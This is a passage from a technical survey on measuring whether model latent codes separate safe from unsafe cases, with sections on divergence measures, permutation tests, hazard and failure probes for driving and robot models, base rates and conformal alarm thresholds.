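The divergence would be the same if the unsafe cases were centred at −1.5, so it doesn't show in which direction risk increases. The formula also assumes that both groups are Gaussian, and fitting the Gaussians adds error. With 16 coordinates, each fit has 152 means, variances and covariances to estimate. Gaussians fitted to two samples of 1,000 codes each from the same distribution have a divergence of about 0.15 on average, although the true value is zero.

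The Bhattacharyya distance, $-\ln\int\sqrt{p\,q}$, is the same in both directions and equals 0.48 here. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) uses it to compare the codes of safe and unsafe prompts in language models, again modeling each group as a Gaussian. The paper bases this assumption on how its plots look, but they are two-dimensional PCA projections and can't confirm the shape in the full space.

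Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) requires no fitted distribution. It compares the similarity of codes within each group with their similarity across groups,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')+\mathbb{E}\,k(s,s')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,s),\qquad k(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2/2\ell^2},$$

where $u,u'$ are random unsafe codes and $s,s'$ are random safe ones. With this kernel $k$, the true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Its size depends heavily on the width $\ell$, which the engineer chooses. For the pair above, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.53 with a width of 1, 0.02 with a width of 10 and 0.01 with a width of 0.01. A very wide kernel makes all codes look alike and a very narrow one makes them all look different, so the number means little until one knows how large it would be by chance.

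### Predicting the group from the code

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), introduced earlier as the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one, is easier to interpret. For two Gaussians on one coordinate it is

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_u-m_s}{\sqrt{v_u+v_s}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{1.36}}\right)\approx 0.90 .$$

An AUC depends only on how a single score ranks the cases. If unsafe pedestrians walk either much slower or much faster than safe ones, the AUC of pace can be 0.5 even though two thresholds would separate the groups perfectly. The AUC also doesn't depend on how common unsafe cases are. Suppose 1 percent of cases are unsafe, and an alarm that goes off when the score is above 1.5 catches half of them. About 7 percent of safe cases would also set it off, so only about 7 percent of alarms would come from unsafe cases.

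A classifier two-sample test uses all the coordinates. The engineer trains a classifier to predict which group a code came from and measures its accuracy on new cases, with equal numbers from each group. The best possible classifier assigns each code to the group with the higher density at that point, and its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any one region. In the running example TV is 0.67, so the best accuracy is 83 percent. No other classifier can do better, so the true accuracy of any classifier gives a lower bound on TV. A result near 50 percent shows only that this classifier found no difference.

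*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to codes of road-test scenarios. It compares two testing campaigns to find out whether a self-driving car met easier traffic in one of them. Accuracy was 53.1 percent on artificial data with a small local difference and 64.9 percent on data with a large difference. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the groups were the same, was 0.012 in both cases. The accuracies correspond to lower bounds on TV of about 0.06 and 0.30, a fivefold difference that the p-values do not show.

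Their method also averages the classifier's output over each code's nearest neighbours to find where the groups differ. An engineer could do the same with safe and unsafe drives to see whether a modest overall accuracy comes from a slight difference everywhere or from one small region where almost all drives are unsafe.

### Measuring clusters

Cluster measures use distances between codes. The silhouette score uses each case's mean distance $a$ to the other cases in its class and its mean distance $b$ to the cases in the nearest other class. It is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ over all cases and lies between −1 and 1. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), which examines safety classifiers that work on a model's codes, combines the silhouette score with two simpler measures. The Fisher ratio is the squared distance between the class averages divided by the variance within the classes,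 and class overlap is the share of codes that lie closer to the wrong class average.

The silhouette score, Fisher ratio and class overlap can all miss a hazard encoded in a direction with little variance. In the earlier example with sixteen coordinates, a threshold on one coordinate classified 99.87 percent of cases correctly. The silhouette score over all sixteen is only about 0.006, because the other fifteen account for nearly all the distance between codes. The Fisher ratio falls from 18 on the useful coordinate to 0.19 over all sixteen. Class overlap would be 0.13 percent if the engineer knew the class averages exactly. If the engineer estimated them from 500 codes per class, small errors in the fifteen irrelevant coordinates would put about a quarter of new codes closer to the wrong class average.

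Cluster purity measures how well the labels match clusters that an algorithm such as k-means formed without them. Each cluster takes the label of its most common class, and purity is the share of cases whose own label matches their cluster's. If 99 percent of cases are safe, purity is at least 0.99 however the cases are clustered. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters, and reaches 1 when every case has its own cluster. A purity figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the class proportions and the number of clusters.

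### Permutation tests and whole scenes

A permutation test shows how large any of these measures would be by chance:

1. Compute the measure with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including any training, tuning of a kernel width or choice of layer.
3. Do this $B$ times, and count the number $b$ of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one.
4. Report the p-value $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

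With 80 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/81, or 0.012, so effects of very different sizes can have the same p-value. The test needs no Gaussian assumption. In many dimensions a plane can easily separate points even when their labels are random, and the test accounts for this because it applies equally to the shuffled labels.

The shuffled labellings must be as plausible as the real one if the label is unrelated to the code. Shuffling labels frame by frame violates this condition when all frames from a drive share one label. Suppose that 100 drives supply 500 frames each, half the drives are labelled unsafe, and two frames from the same drive have a correlation of 0.5 on some latent coordinate. The variance of the difference between the group averages is then about $1+499\times0.5\approx250$ times as large as it would be with independent frames. A test at the 5 percent level that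 treats the frames as independent would find a significant difference about 90 percent of the time, even if the labels were unrelated to the code.

The remedy is to shuffle the labels of whole drives, scenes or episodes. A classifier test also has to hold out whole drives, scenes or episodes, for the reason given earlier. The amount of evidence depends on the number of drives rather than the number of frames.

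### Three kinds of collision

One of the clearest separations comes from a small autoencoder trained on crashes. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described each collision by seven numbers: the other car's position relative to the self-driving car (two numbers), the sine and cosine of its relative heading, its relative speed, and the speeds of the two cars. A variational autoencoder compressed these to five latent coordinates. K-means clusters had a purity of 0.99 in the latent space and 0.58 on the original features.

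The sample for this comparison had 7,000 states for each of three collision types: front impacts, left sideswipes and right sideswipes. Despite the paper's title, Lu and colleagues constructed these collisions rather than using recorded crashes. They combined cars that were changing lanes in highD, a dataset of ordinary traffic, with nearby cars recorded at other times. They then treated the colliding cars as overlapping rectangles and labeled each collision by the direction of the shortest push that would separate them.

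With three equally common classes, a purity of 0.99 is far above the minimum of one third. Neither the autoencoder nor k-means used the labels, so the score isn't a result of fitting to them. But the label is a function of the cars' relative position and heading, which the autoencoder received as inputs, so the inputs already contained the information needed to separate the classes. The autoencoder arranged the codes so that k-means could recover the classes, and some of that benefit may come from scaling. The encoder normalises its inputs, whereas k-means on features in their original units would give more weight to speeds that vary by several metres per second than to a sideways offset of a metre or two. K-means on features rescaled to equal variance would show how much the autoencoder itself contributes.

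The arrangement helped generate crashes of a chosen type. In 1,000 simulations per method, steering traffic towards a latent cluster produced the intended sideswipe in 14.7 percent of runs for one side and 11.0 percent for the other. A simpler method that chose among ready-made predictions did so in 1.2 and 0.7 percent.

The result doesn't show whether encodings separate by degree of risk, because every state in the sample is a collision. A test of risk would also need near misses and safe passes, with a label such as impact speed. It would need to compare cases of the same collision type, since a cluster of front impacts could contain both a gentle bump and a fatal crash.

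### Separation that training puts there

Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, labelled driving behaviour as safe, neutral or unsafe. They scored how critical each recorded situation was, using indicators such as time to collision, and compared this with the score if the driver had continued at constant speed. Behaviour that made the situation more critical counted as unsafe. They then trained a 16-dimensional code with a contrastive loss, which pulls codes with the same label together and pushes codes with different labels apart, and refined it on 385 trajectories from videos of real accidents.

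In Stoler and colleagues' UMAP plots, the full training gives increasingly structured clusters that match the safety labels. But on held-out data, a linear classifier predicted the label with only 46.8 percent accuracy, compared with 44.1 percent for codes trained without the contrastive loss and about 33 percent by chance, since the classes were roughly equal in size. The silhouette score rose from 0.177 to 0.198, but they calculated it for smaller clusters inside each safety class, so it doesn't measure the separation of safe from unsafe.

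A nonlinear classifier might do better. The code was still useful despite the weak separation. The researchers used distance to known unsafe codes to choose challenging behaviour for other cars in simulated training. Driving agents trained this way succeeded in 42.8 percent of tests, compared with 33.9 percent when the code had neither the contrastive training nor the refinement.

Offline safe reinforcement learning would suit separation tests well because its datasets record a cost at every step. Researchers in this field train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on recorded episodes without further trial and error. They usually judge a latent space by how the policy behaves, and direct tests of whether codes separate by cost are hard to find. Outside the offline setting, *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes safe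 and unsafe training states as "clearly separated", but the evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot.

Several later methods encourage separation through their training, so finding it would be unsurprising. The encoder in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) receives the remaining cost budget and a safety score as inputs. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a CVAE to reconstruct safe actions. In the related setting where an agent still explores, *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) pushes the codes of safe and unsafe states apart and treats a new state as unsafe if its code is close to the stored codes of unsafe states.

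Policy results are weak evidence about separation. *OSIL* (2026) reports that a contrastive loss led to policies with lower costs on all tasks except Swimmer-Velocity, but this doesn't show how far apart the codes were. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples codes from a narrower distribution when the estimated danger is high. On all four tasks in one comparison, the method kept the average cost within the limit, with returns at least as high as those of any fixed width that also met the limit. But a separate network estimates the danger from the state and the proposed action, so the policy could be safe even if the codes of safe and unsafe actions were thoroughly mixed.

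### Good and bad decisions that overlap

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) regard overlap as an advantage in *From Suboptimal to Optimal*. They encode ten-step pieces of recorded behaviour from simulated walking and running robots. They divide the recordings by return, the total reward of a whole run, and train a model to move the codes of low-return runs towards those of high-return runs in a single step. The two groups overlap heavily in t-SNE plots and in density curves for the first three latent coordinates. Lu and colleagues conclude that poor and good decisions share one latent space, which makes it feasible to improve a decision by moving its code.

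The plots support a weaker conclusion. Lu and colleagues call the density curves quantitative but don't calculate how well one could tell the groups apart, and groups that overlap in each coordinate can still differ clearly in the full space. If two groups differed by 0.4 standard deviations in each of sixteen independent coordinates, their density curves would overlap by 84 percent in every coordinate, but a classifier using all sixteen would be right 79 percent of the time.

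Some overlap is to be expected because a run that ends in a fall may contain many good ten-step pieces, all of which are labelled low-return. The decoder also receives the robot's state, so the same code can produce a good action in one state and a bad one in another. The complete method scored 90.9 on average, compared with 86.1 when a direct mapping replaced the movement through latent space. This suggests that the movement helps, but doesn't test whether overlap makes it possible. The labels also record reward, not harm, so the study doesn't show whether hazardous decisions would overlap with safe ones to the same extent.

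### When danger changes sides between scenes

Overlap can also result from pooling scenes. In RAP's reversed crossings, fast walking is dangerous in one scene and slow walking in the other. Let a latent coordinate $z$ represent pace, with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. In the first scene, safe codes are centred at −2 and unsafe codes at 2. In the second, the centres are exchanged. Within the first scene the AUC is

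$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx 0.998,$$

and the second has the same value if low values of $z$ count as dangerous.

If the engineer pools equal numbers of codes from both scenes, half the safe codes are centred at −2 and half at 2, and the same is true of the unsafe codes. The two distributions are identical, so the AUC is 0.5 and the KL divergence, the MMD and the total variation distance are all zero. No classifier that receives only $z$, however powerful, can do better than chance.

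With three scenes of the first kind for every one of the second, the pooled AUC is 0.75. Like the straight-line fit earlier, the readout ranks cases backwards in a quarter of the scenes, even though the pooled AUC makes it look moderately useful.

Pooling cases from different scenes can also make safe and unsafe codes appear separated when they aren't separated within any scene. Suppose that 90 percent of cases are unsafe at a busy junction and 10 percent on a quiet road, with equal numbers of cases from each. Codes from the junction are centred at 3 and codes from the road at −3, whatever the outcome. The AUC is 0.5 within each place but 0.90 in the pooled data, because the code differs by place. The code would help to choose a safer route, but not to tell which of a pedestrian's possible futures at the junction is dangerous.

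Conditioning on the scene resolves both cases. The engineer can calculate the AUC in each scene and average the results. For the permutation test, the engineer can shuffle the labels only within scenes. If the dangerous direction may differ between scenes, choosing the better direction in each one inflates the average. With five safe and five unsafe codes per scene and meaningless labels, the average would be about 0.65 instead of 0.5. The engineer therefore has to choose the direction again in every shuffle, or choose it using separate codes from the same scene.

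This works for a forecaster, which can produce many codes for one scene, but a recorded scene usually happens once and has one outcome. For recorded scenes, the classifier needs a description of the scene, $c$, such as the positions of the car and the pedestrian. If $c$ is 1 for the first crossing and −1 for the second, the product $cz$ is high when there is danger at either crossing, and its pooled AUC is 0.998. A linear classifier that receives $c$ and $z$ without their product still fails, because the effect of $z$ changes sign with $c$. The engineer should test the classifier on entirely new scenes and compare it with one that receives only $c$. At the two crossings, adding the code raises the AUC from 0.5 to 0.998. For the junction and the quiet road, the place alone gives 0.90, and adding the code doesn't improve it.

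## Probes for hazard and failure

A classifier that separates safe from unsafe latent vectors in new scenes can also be used to warn of danger. The engineer runs the main model as usual, passes each latent vector to the classifier, and treats the output as the estimated probability of danger. Researchers have built such probes for driving models and robot arms. How useful these probes are depends on what they are compared with and how rare the danger is in use.

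### Building a probe

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the main model, so that fitting the probe can't change what the latent vectors contain.
2. Record episodes, and save the latent vector $z$ at each step with a label $y$, which is 1 for a hazard and 0 otherwise. For an early warning, the label refers to the next few seconds instead of the present.
3. Divide the episodes into training, validation and test sets, keeping every episode whole.
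4. Fit a small predictor to the training set.
5. Choose its settings on the validation set, and measure its accuracy once on the test set.

The simplest predictor is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability,

$$p(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}},$$

and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[y_i\log p(z_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-p(z_i))\big]+\lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

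The first term is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second penalises large weights to limit overfitting, since a plane in hundreds of dimensions can separate almost any labelling of a small training set. A small neural network can replace the weighted sum when danger depends on a combination of coordinates, as in the two crossings where the dangerous pace depends on the scene. Part of the probe's accuracy may then come from the network's own capacity.

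### What the controls exclude

Suppose a hazard probe has an AUC of 0.85 on unseen episodes. Four controls help to determine whether the main model's training contributed to that score, which the AUC alone doesn't show.

**Random labels** show how much a probe can achieve by memorising. In Hewitt and Liang's control task for language models, every word in the vocabulary has a fixed random label. Because a word keeps its label in every sentence, a probe can do well on new sentences, but only by memorising each word's label. A driving engineer could give each stretch of road a random label and test the probe on new drives along the same roads. If the probe predicts those labels nearly as well as it predicts hazards, it may just recognise roads where hazards are common. Shuffling labels between episodes wouldn't reveal this, because shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new drives.

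**An untrained encoder** has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. If a probe does almost as well on its codes as on the trained encoder's, most of the result comes from the architecture and the input rather than from training.

**Comparison with the raw input** shows whether the latent space is needed. An encoder can make information about the hazard easier to extract from the camera image, but it can't add any. The comparison can also be with a simple rule based on measured distances, such as "warn about anything within 10 metres".

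Hazards often last for several seconds, so a probe that only detects current hazards will predict hazards two seconds ahead fairly well. To check whether a probe is forecasting, the engineer can compare its predictions with a baseline read from the current latent code, or test it only on episodes that start without a hazard.

A probe can pass all four controls even if nothing uses the hazard information. For example, a video model might encode the brake lights of the car ahead, while the driving policy built on it does not use that information.

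### Hazards in predicted latent states

In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent world model can forecast hazards. Their driving system includes a frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2, a general video model. It encodes two frames a quarter of a second apart, so the code contains some information about motion. Each code is a 16 by 16 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position, or 262,144 in total. A second network, the predictor, takes the current code, the car's motion and a series of actions, and returns codes for five later moments, half a second apart.

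The researchers trained a small probe on codes of real frames from the CARLA driving simulator, using the hazard flag stored with each frame as the label. They applied the probe, unchanged, to 5,095 held-out clips that start without a hazard. For each later moment in a clip, they tested it on three codes: the code of the first frame, the code predicted for that moment, and the code of the real frame at that moment.

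| Seconds ahead | AUC, first frame | AUC, predicted code | AUC, true later code | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 73% |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 49% |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 78% |
| 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 62% |
| 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 53% |

The predicted code does better than the first frame at every horizon, and its advantage is largest at two seconds. The last column divides this advantage by the true later code's advantage over the first frame. The resulting shares are sensitive to small errors where these advantages are small. At half a second, for example, the rounded AUCs give 60 percent instead of 73.

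Even on the true later code, the probe's AUC is only 0.72 to 0.79, so it often misses a hazard that is already present. Better forecasts alone could not improve its results much.

The first-frame baseline shows that the predictor does more than copy its input. But the baseline is lenient, because the probe was trained to recognise present hazards and is tested here on later ones. A probe trained on first-frame codes with the later labels would be a stricter test and might narrow the gap.

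The actions could also explain some of the advantage, because Xie and colleagues gave the predictor the actions that the expert driver went on to take. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian, the predicted code can reflect the hazard even if the first frame contains no sign of the pedestrian. The predictor does respond to actions: at two seconds, the average difference between predicted and true codes was 0.45 with the real actions, 0.52 with all actions set to zero, and 0.47 with the sideways movements reversed and magnified tenfold. A probe that receives the first frame and the actions, without the predictor, would show how much the actions reveal. On the road, the future actions are unknown, so the system substitutes a standard manoeuvre for each instruction. The AUCs in the table don't cover that case.

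The experiment has no control with random labels, an untrained encoder or raw input. The comparison between predicted and first-frame codes doesn't need these controls, because both use the same encoder and probe. But they would be needed to show that V-JEPA 2's training makes hazards readable.

The AUCs also don't show that the driving system uses the hazard information. When Xie and colleagues added the predicted codes to a version of their system that lacked them, the share of instructions it carried out correctly with no other traffic rose from 59.8 to 83.0 percent. Under unsafe instructions, collisions over 150 routes fell only from 40 to 38. The system evidently uses the codes, but perhaps mostly for something other than avoiding collisions.

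### Labels from a vision-language model

Simulators don't provide labels for some dangers, such as failing to make way for an ambulance. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gets labels from a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, by querying it on every tenth frame and assuming that each answer holds for the next nine. It then trains a small classifier to reproduce those answers from the latent states of a recurrent world model. The classifier takes about 9 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.9 seconds for a large model queried over a network.

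In simulated scenes with emergency vehicles, roadworks and school buses, the classifier was right on 89.5 percent of frames and found 94.4 percent of the unsafe ones. GPT-5-mini, a vision-language model that judged every frame directly, was right on 94.1 percent of frames and found 90.4 percent of the unsafe ones. Answering "safe" every time would have been right on 38.5 percent of frames, so about 61.5 percent were unsafe. With that proportion, the published scores imply that the classifier raised false alarms on about 18 percent of safe frames, and GPT-5-mini on about 1 percent. In the emergency-vehicle scenes, the classifier's false-alarm rate was about 25 percent.

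In the paper's early-warning results, the first alarm came on average 2.5 seconds before the annotated start of the hazard, compared with 0.05 seconds for GPT-5-mini. The world model's ability to simulate the next 50 frames may explain some of this lead. However, a false alarm early in a clip also counts as lead time. A detector that fired at random on a quarter of frames, at ten frames per second, would usually go off within the first half-second, and all the time from then until the hazard would count as lead time. The reported lead is therefore not convincing without the false-alarm rate before the hazard in the same clips.

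Cheng and colleagues measured false alarms separately, over 30 minutes of normal driving. The raw classifier flagged 8.3 percent of frames. They reduced this to 1.0 percent by using two thresholds, so that the alarm switches on only when the safety score falls below the lower one and off only when it rises above the higher one. That is still about 18 seconds of false warnings in half an hour. Another risk is that the classifier learns any systematic mistakes by the labelling model as correct answers.

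### A latent model trained for risk

*RiskWorld* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses risk labels to train the latent dynamics themselves. Its model also starts from frozen V-JEPA 2 features, but it builds a separate latent state for each road user, predicts its changes over three seconds, and returns a risk score. Training penalises errors in predicting future distances and in identifying which road user becomes dangerous. Its success shows that a latent model can learn to represent risk when trained with risk labels, but doesn't show that a model trained only to predict the world does so.

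On RiskBench, a set of 6,916 simulated scenarios, the model had an F1 score of 63.0 percent, compared with 53.6 percent for a rule that flags everything within 10 metres. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged objects that are really dangerous, and recall, the share of dangerous objects that get flagged. In scenes without any dangerous interaction, the model's false-alarm rate was 2.1 percent and the rule's was 15.2 percent. In collision scenes, though, the rule found 62.4 percent of the dangerous objects and the model only 40.4 percent. The model's main advantage is fewer false warnings, so someone mainly worried about missed collisions might still prefer the rule.

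Li and colleagues also compared their forecasts with a baseline that repeats the current risk score at every later step. For forecasts three seconds ahead, the model's Brier score (the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome) was 59.8 percent lower than the baseline's. The comparison covered only objects that became dangerous, so a model that always predicted rising risk would also beat the baseline. The comparison would have to include objects that stayed harmless to show that the model can tell them from dangerous ones.

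The frozen video features contributed more than the step-by-step prediction of the future did. Without the features, F1 fell to 50.6 percent and false alarms rose to 21.3 percent. When Li and colleagues removed the step-by-step prediction but still trained the model on future distances and risks, F1 fell only to 60.2 percent.

### Unfamiliarity as a sign of danger

Labels are unnecessary if danger makes the latent code itself look unusual. Nazeri, Card and colleagues (2026), in *HYDRA*, relied on this idea for a robot navigation model. Hydra predicts future camera views using a codebook of 2,048 learned vectors $c_k$. From a predicted vector $\hat z$ and the probabilities $p_k$ that the model gives to the codebook entries, the planner computes

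$$e=\min_k\|\hat z-c_k\|,\qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k .$$

The quantisation error $e$ is large when no entry resembles the predicted view, and the entropy $H$ is large when the model spreads probability over many entries. Hydra's training drives contained no collisions, so the view just before an impact should be unfamiliar and make both $e$ and $H$ large.

In one demonstration, the researchers simulated a path straight into an obstacle. Both signals rose as the robot approached it. The model then generated clear pavement where the obstacle stood, and both signals fell. A planner that checked only the end of the simulated path would have missed the obstacle.

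Hydra sometimes fails to distinguish unfamiliarity from danger. Leaves and grass raised the quantisation error almost as much as a real obstacle did, because fine textures are hard to reconstruct. Nazeri and colleagues expect flat walls, which are easy to reconstruct, to raise it too little. Pedestrians sometimes disappeared from the predicted views, probably because they occupy so few pixels, and a signal computed from such a view can't warn about them. Agreement between the two signals is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sensors, since both signals come from the same prediction.

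Quantisation error and entropy may still help a planner. In a blind-corner test, a four-legged robot with both signals in its cost function averaged 0.2 collisions per run. This rose to 0.5 without the quantisation error and 0.4 without the entropy. With ten runs per version, differences of this size could easily be chance, but a wheeled robot showed the same pattern, averaging 0.2 collisions with both signals, 0.6 without the quantisation error and 0.8 without the entropy.

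### Failure probes for robot arms

Probes have also become common for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return a robot's movements. *SAFE* (2025) describes probes that read the last layer of three such models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. The only label is whether the whole episode ended in success or failure. One version applies a small network $g$ to the features $e_\tau$ at each step and adds up the results,

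$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\frac{1}{1+e^{-g(e_\tau)}} .$$

Training pushes this score up throughout failed episodes and down throughout successful ones. The probe takes less than a millisecond per step.

The researchers tested the probes on tasks left out of training, which is stricter than holding out episodes of familiar tasks. The summing probe's AUC, averaged over four simulated benchmarks, was 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. The best alternative on new tasks compared each feature vector with its nearest neighbours among stored successes and failures, and scored 0.74. Measures of the model's own uncertainty about its output scored between 0.54 and 0.62. Some information about failure therefore carries over between tasks, and most of it is available without training a probe.

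The AUC uses the highest score in the whole episode, including scores from after the robot has dropped the object, so it measures detection by the end of the episode rather than early warning. A summed score can also be higher for failures just because they last longer, if successful episodes stop at completion and failed ones continue to a time limit. Comparing episodes at the same step avoids this problem.

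Some examples in *SAFE* illustrate the difference between a model having information about a failure in its features and using that information. In one, OpenVLA misses an object but continues with the movement for putting it down. The probe raises an alarm based on OpenVLA's features, but the robot does not try the grasp again.

### Rare hazards and false alarms

A probe can be much better than the alarm in the earlier AUC example and still give mostly false warnings when hazards are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of states are hazardous, and that a probe detects 90 percent of these while raising false alarms in 5 percent of safe states. Out of 10,000 states, it flags 90 of the 100 hazardous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15 percent:

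$$\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx0.154 .$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 percent for half of the alarms to be real. At ten states per second, all 585 alarms would occur within 17 minutes.

An engineer could wait for two alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, detection would fall to 81 percent and false alarms to 0.25 percent, so about 77 percent of alarms would be real. But a hedge that causes an error in one frame will probably cause another in the next, so the actual improvement may be much smaller.

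Test sets often hide this problem because they contain so many hazards. In LSRE's test scenes, about 89 percent of the flagged frames were unsafe. If only 1 percent of all frames were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, that figure would be about 5 percent. SAFE's real-robot episodes include 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, which is sensible for measuring AUC but doesn't reflect how often a useful robot fails.

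The probe's probabilities also depend on how common hazards were in its training data, as the plasma map's disruption rates did. A probe is calibrated if, among all the states to which it assigns a probability of 0.9, about 90 percent are hazardous. To restore calibration when the share of hazards changes, let $\pi$ be the share in training and $\pi'$ the share in use. If the codes within each class look the same in both, the corrected odds are

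$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)} .$$

If hazards make up half of the training states but only 1 percent of the states in use, a predicted hazard probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) corrects to odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 percent. The correction doesn't change the order of the states, so the AUC stays the same. It doesn't help if hazards look different in use than in training.

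### Conformal thresholds

Instead of correcting probabilities, an engineer can choose the alarm threshold from past successes, with a limit on false alarms. This method is called conformal prediction. In a simple version for robot episodes, the engineer first computes the average score $\mu_t$ at each step of some successful episodes. For each of $n$ other successful episodes, the engineer records the furthest that the score rises above this average,

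$$S_j=\max_t\big(s_t^{(j)}-\mu_t\big).$$

The margin $q$ is the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of the $S_j$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms. The alarm goes off whenever $s_t>\mu_t+q$.

With 99 episodes and $\alpha=0.05$, $q$ is the 95th smallest value. If a new successful episode is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally probable, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds $q$ only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm at any time during the episode is at most 5 percent. This bound holds even if the scores aren't Gaussian and the probe isn't calibrated.

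Even a probe that returned random numbers would have the same guarantee, because the guarantee covers only successful episodes and places no limit on missed failures. The guarantee also leaves the base-rate problem unsolved.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a robot. SAFE's researchers set their thresholds on familiar tasks and used them on new ones, where nothing ensures that successful episodes will score as they did on the familiar tasks. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested a SAFE probe for π0 on a real robot arm with new objects and tasks, clutter and different lighting. Averaged over values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, its F1 was 0.41. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, because about 58 percent of the test episodes failed, although such an alarm would be useless. The probe's lower score shows that it missed many failures, raised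 many false alarms, or both.

Rajaprakash and colleagues then reran the robot with distracting objects and reworded instructions, and used the new episodes both to train the probe and to set its threshold. F1 rose to 0.54 for π0, still below the score for constant alarms. For π0-FAST it rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for constant alarms. The paper also reports ROC areas for π0 of 0.26 before the change and 0.38 after, but these cover only the thresholds tried, so they can't be compared with the AUCs in SAFE.

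Adding varied episodes makes the calibration data more like deployment conditions, but the guarantee still fails for changes the data doesn't include. Rajaprakash and colleagues therefore don't assume that the original and altered episodes are exchangeable. An engineer can look for a failure of the guarantee by counting alarms in successful episodes after deployment. If the false-alarm rate were really 5 percent, 11 or more of 100 independent successful episodes would trigger alarms only about 1 percent of the time.

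## Moving along a latent direction and decoding the result

A hazard probe can be accurate even if the model's outputs don't depend on the direction the probe reads. An engineer can test for dependence by moving a code along that direction, decoding it again and comparing the outputs. Researchers have run this experiment most often on pictures of faces, where a direction may add a smile or glasses, but it works the same way for vehicle paths and game scenes.

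### The experiment and its controls

Let $u$ be a latent direction, a vector of length 1. The engineer takes a code $z$, keeps the context $x$ fixed, and decodes $g(z+tu,x)$ for several step sizes, such as $t=-2,-1,0,1,2$. For the pedestrian at the kerb, this might produce five crossings, each slightly faster than the last. The engineer computes the cost of each path with the original formula, not with the probe that supplied the direction. After repeating the sweep for many codes and scenes, the engineer should report the results for each scene separately, because the dangerous pace can differ between scenes, as it does at RAP's two crossings.

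For small steps the cost map is nearly linear,

$$C(z+tu)\approx C(z)+t\,u\cdot\nabla C(z),$$

so over a short distance the cost rises steadily along about half of all directions and falls steadily along the others. A graded response is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is more persuasive if it continues over the whole range of ordinary codes, and if it is much larger than the response to random directions.

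Random directions are a less demanding comparison in latent spaces with more dimensions. On average, a random direction has 64 percent of the effect of the steepest one in two dimensions, 20 percent in sixteen and 3.5 percent in 512. In 512 dimensions, even a direction 80 degrees from the gradient would have five times the effect of a typical random one. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels, repeat the search for a direction, and measure how much the cost changes along the direction it finds.

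The engineer also has to record what else changes, such as the pedestrian's heading or the curvature of her path. The decoded paths have to remain realistic, because a path that jumps sideways into the car has a high collision cost but doesn't represent a real danger. Checking the paths against acceleration limits or recorded paths tests realism better than using a score from the model that produced them.

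### Choosing the direction

Researchers usually obtain $u$ in one of these ways:

- They take a principal component of many codes. This needs no labels, but a person has to decode each component to find out what it changes.
- They fit a linear classifier to safe and unsafe codes. Its boundary is the set where $w\cdot z+b=0$, and $u=w/\|w\|$ is the normal, which points straight away from the boundary. An attribute that happens to be more common among unsafe cases can tilt it.
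- They compute the gradient of the cost map, $u=\nabla C(z)/\|\nabla C(z)\|$, which gives the fastest increase in cost per unit step. It differs from code to code and from scene to scene.
- They optimise a vector for a named concept, such as "female" or "no violence", until adding it to the model's internal state makes the concept appear in the output.

### From adversarial networks to diffusion models

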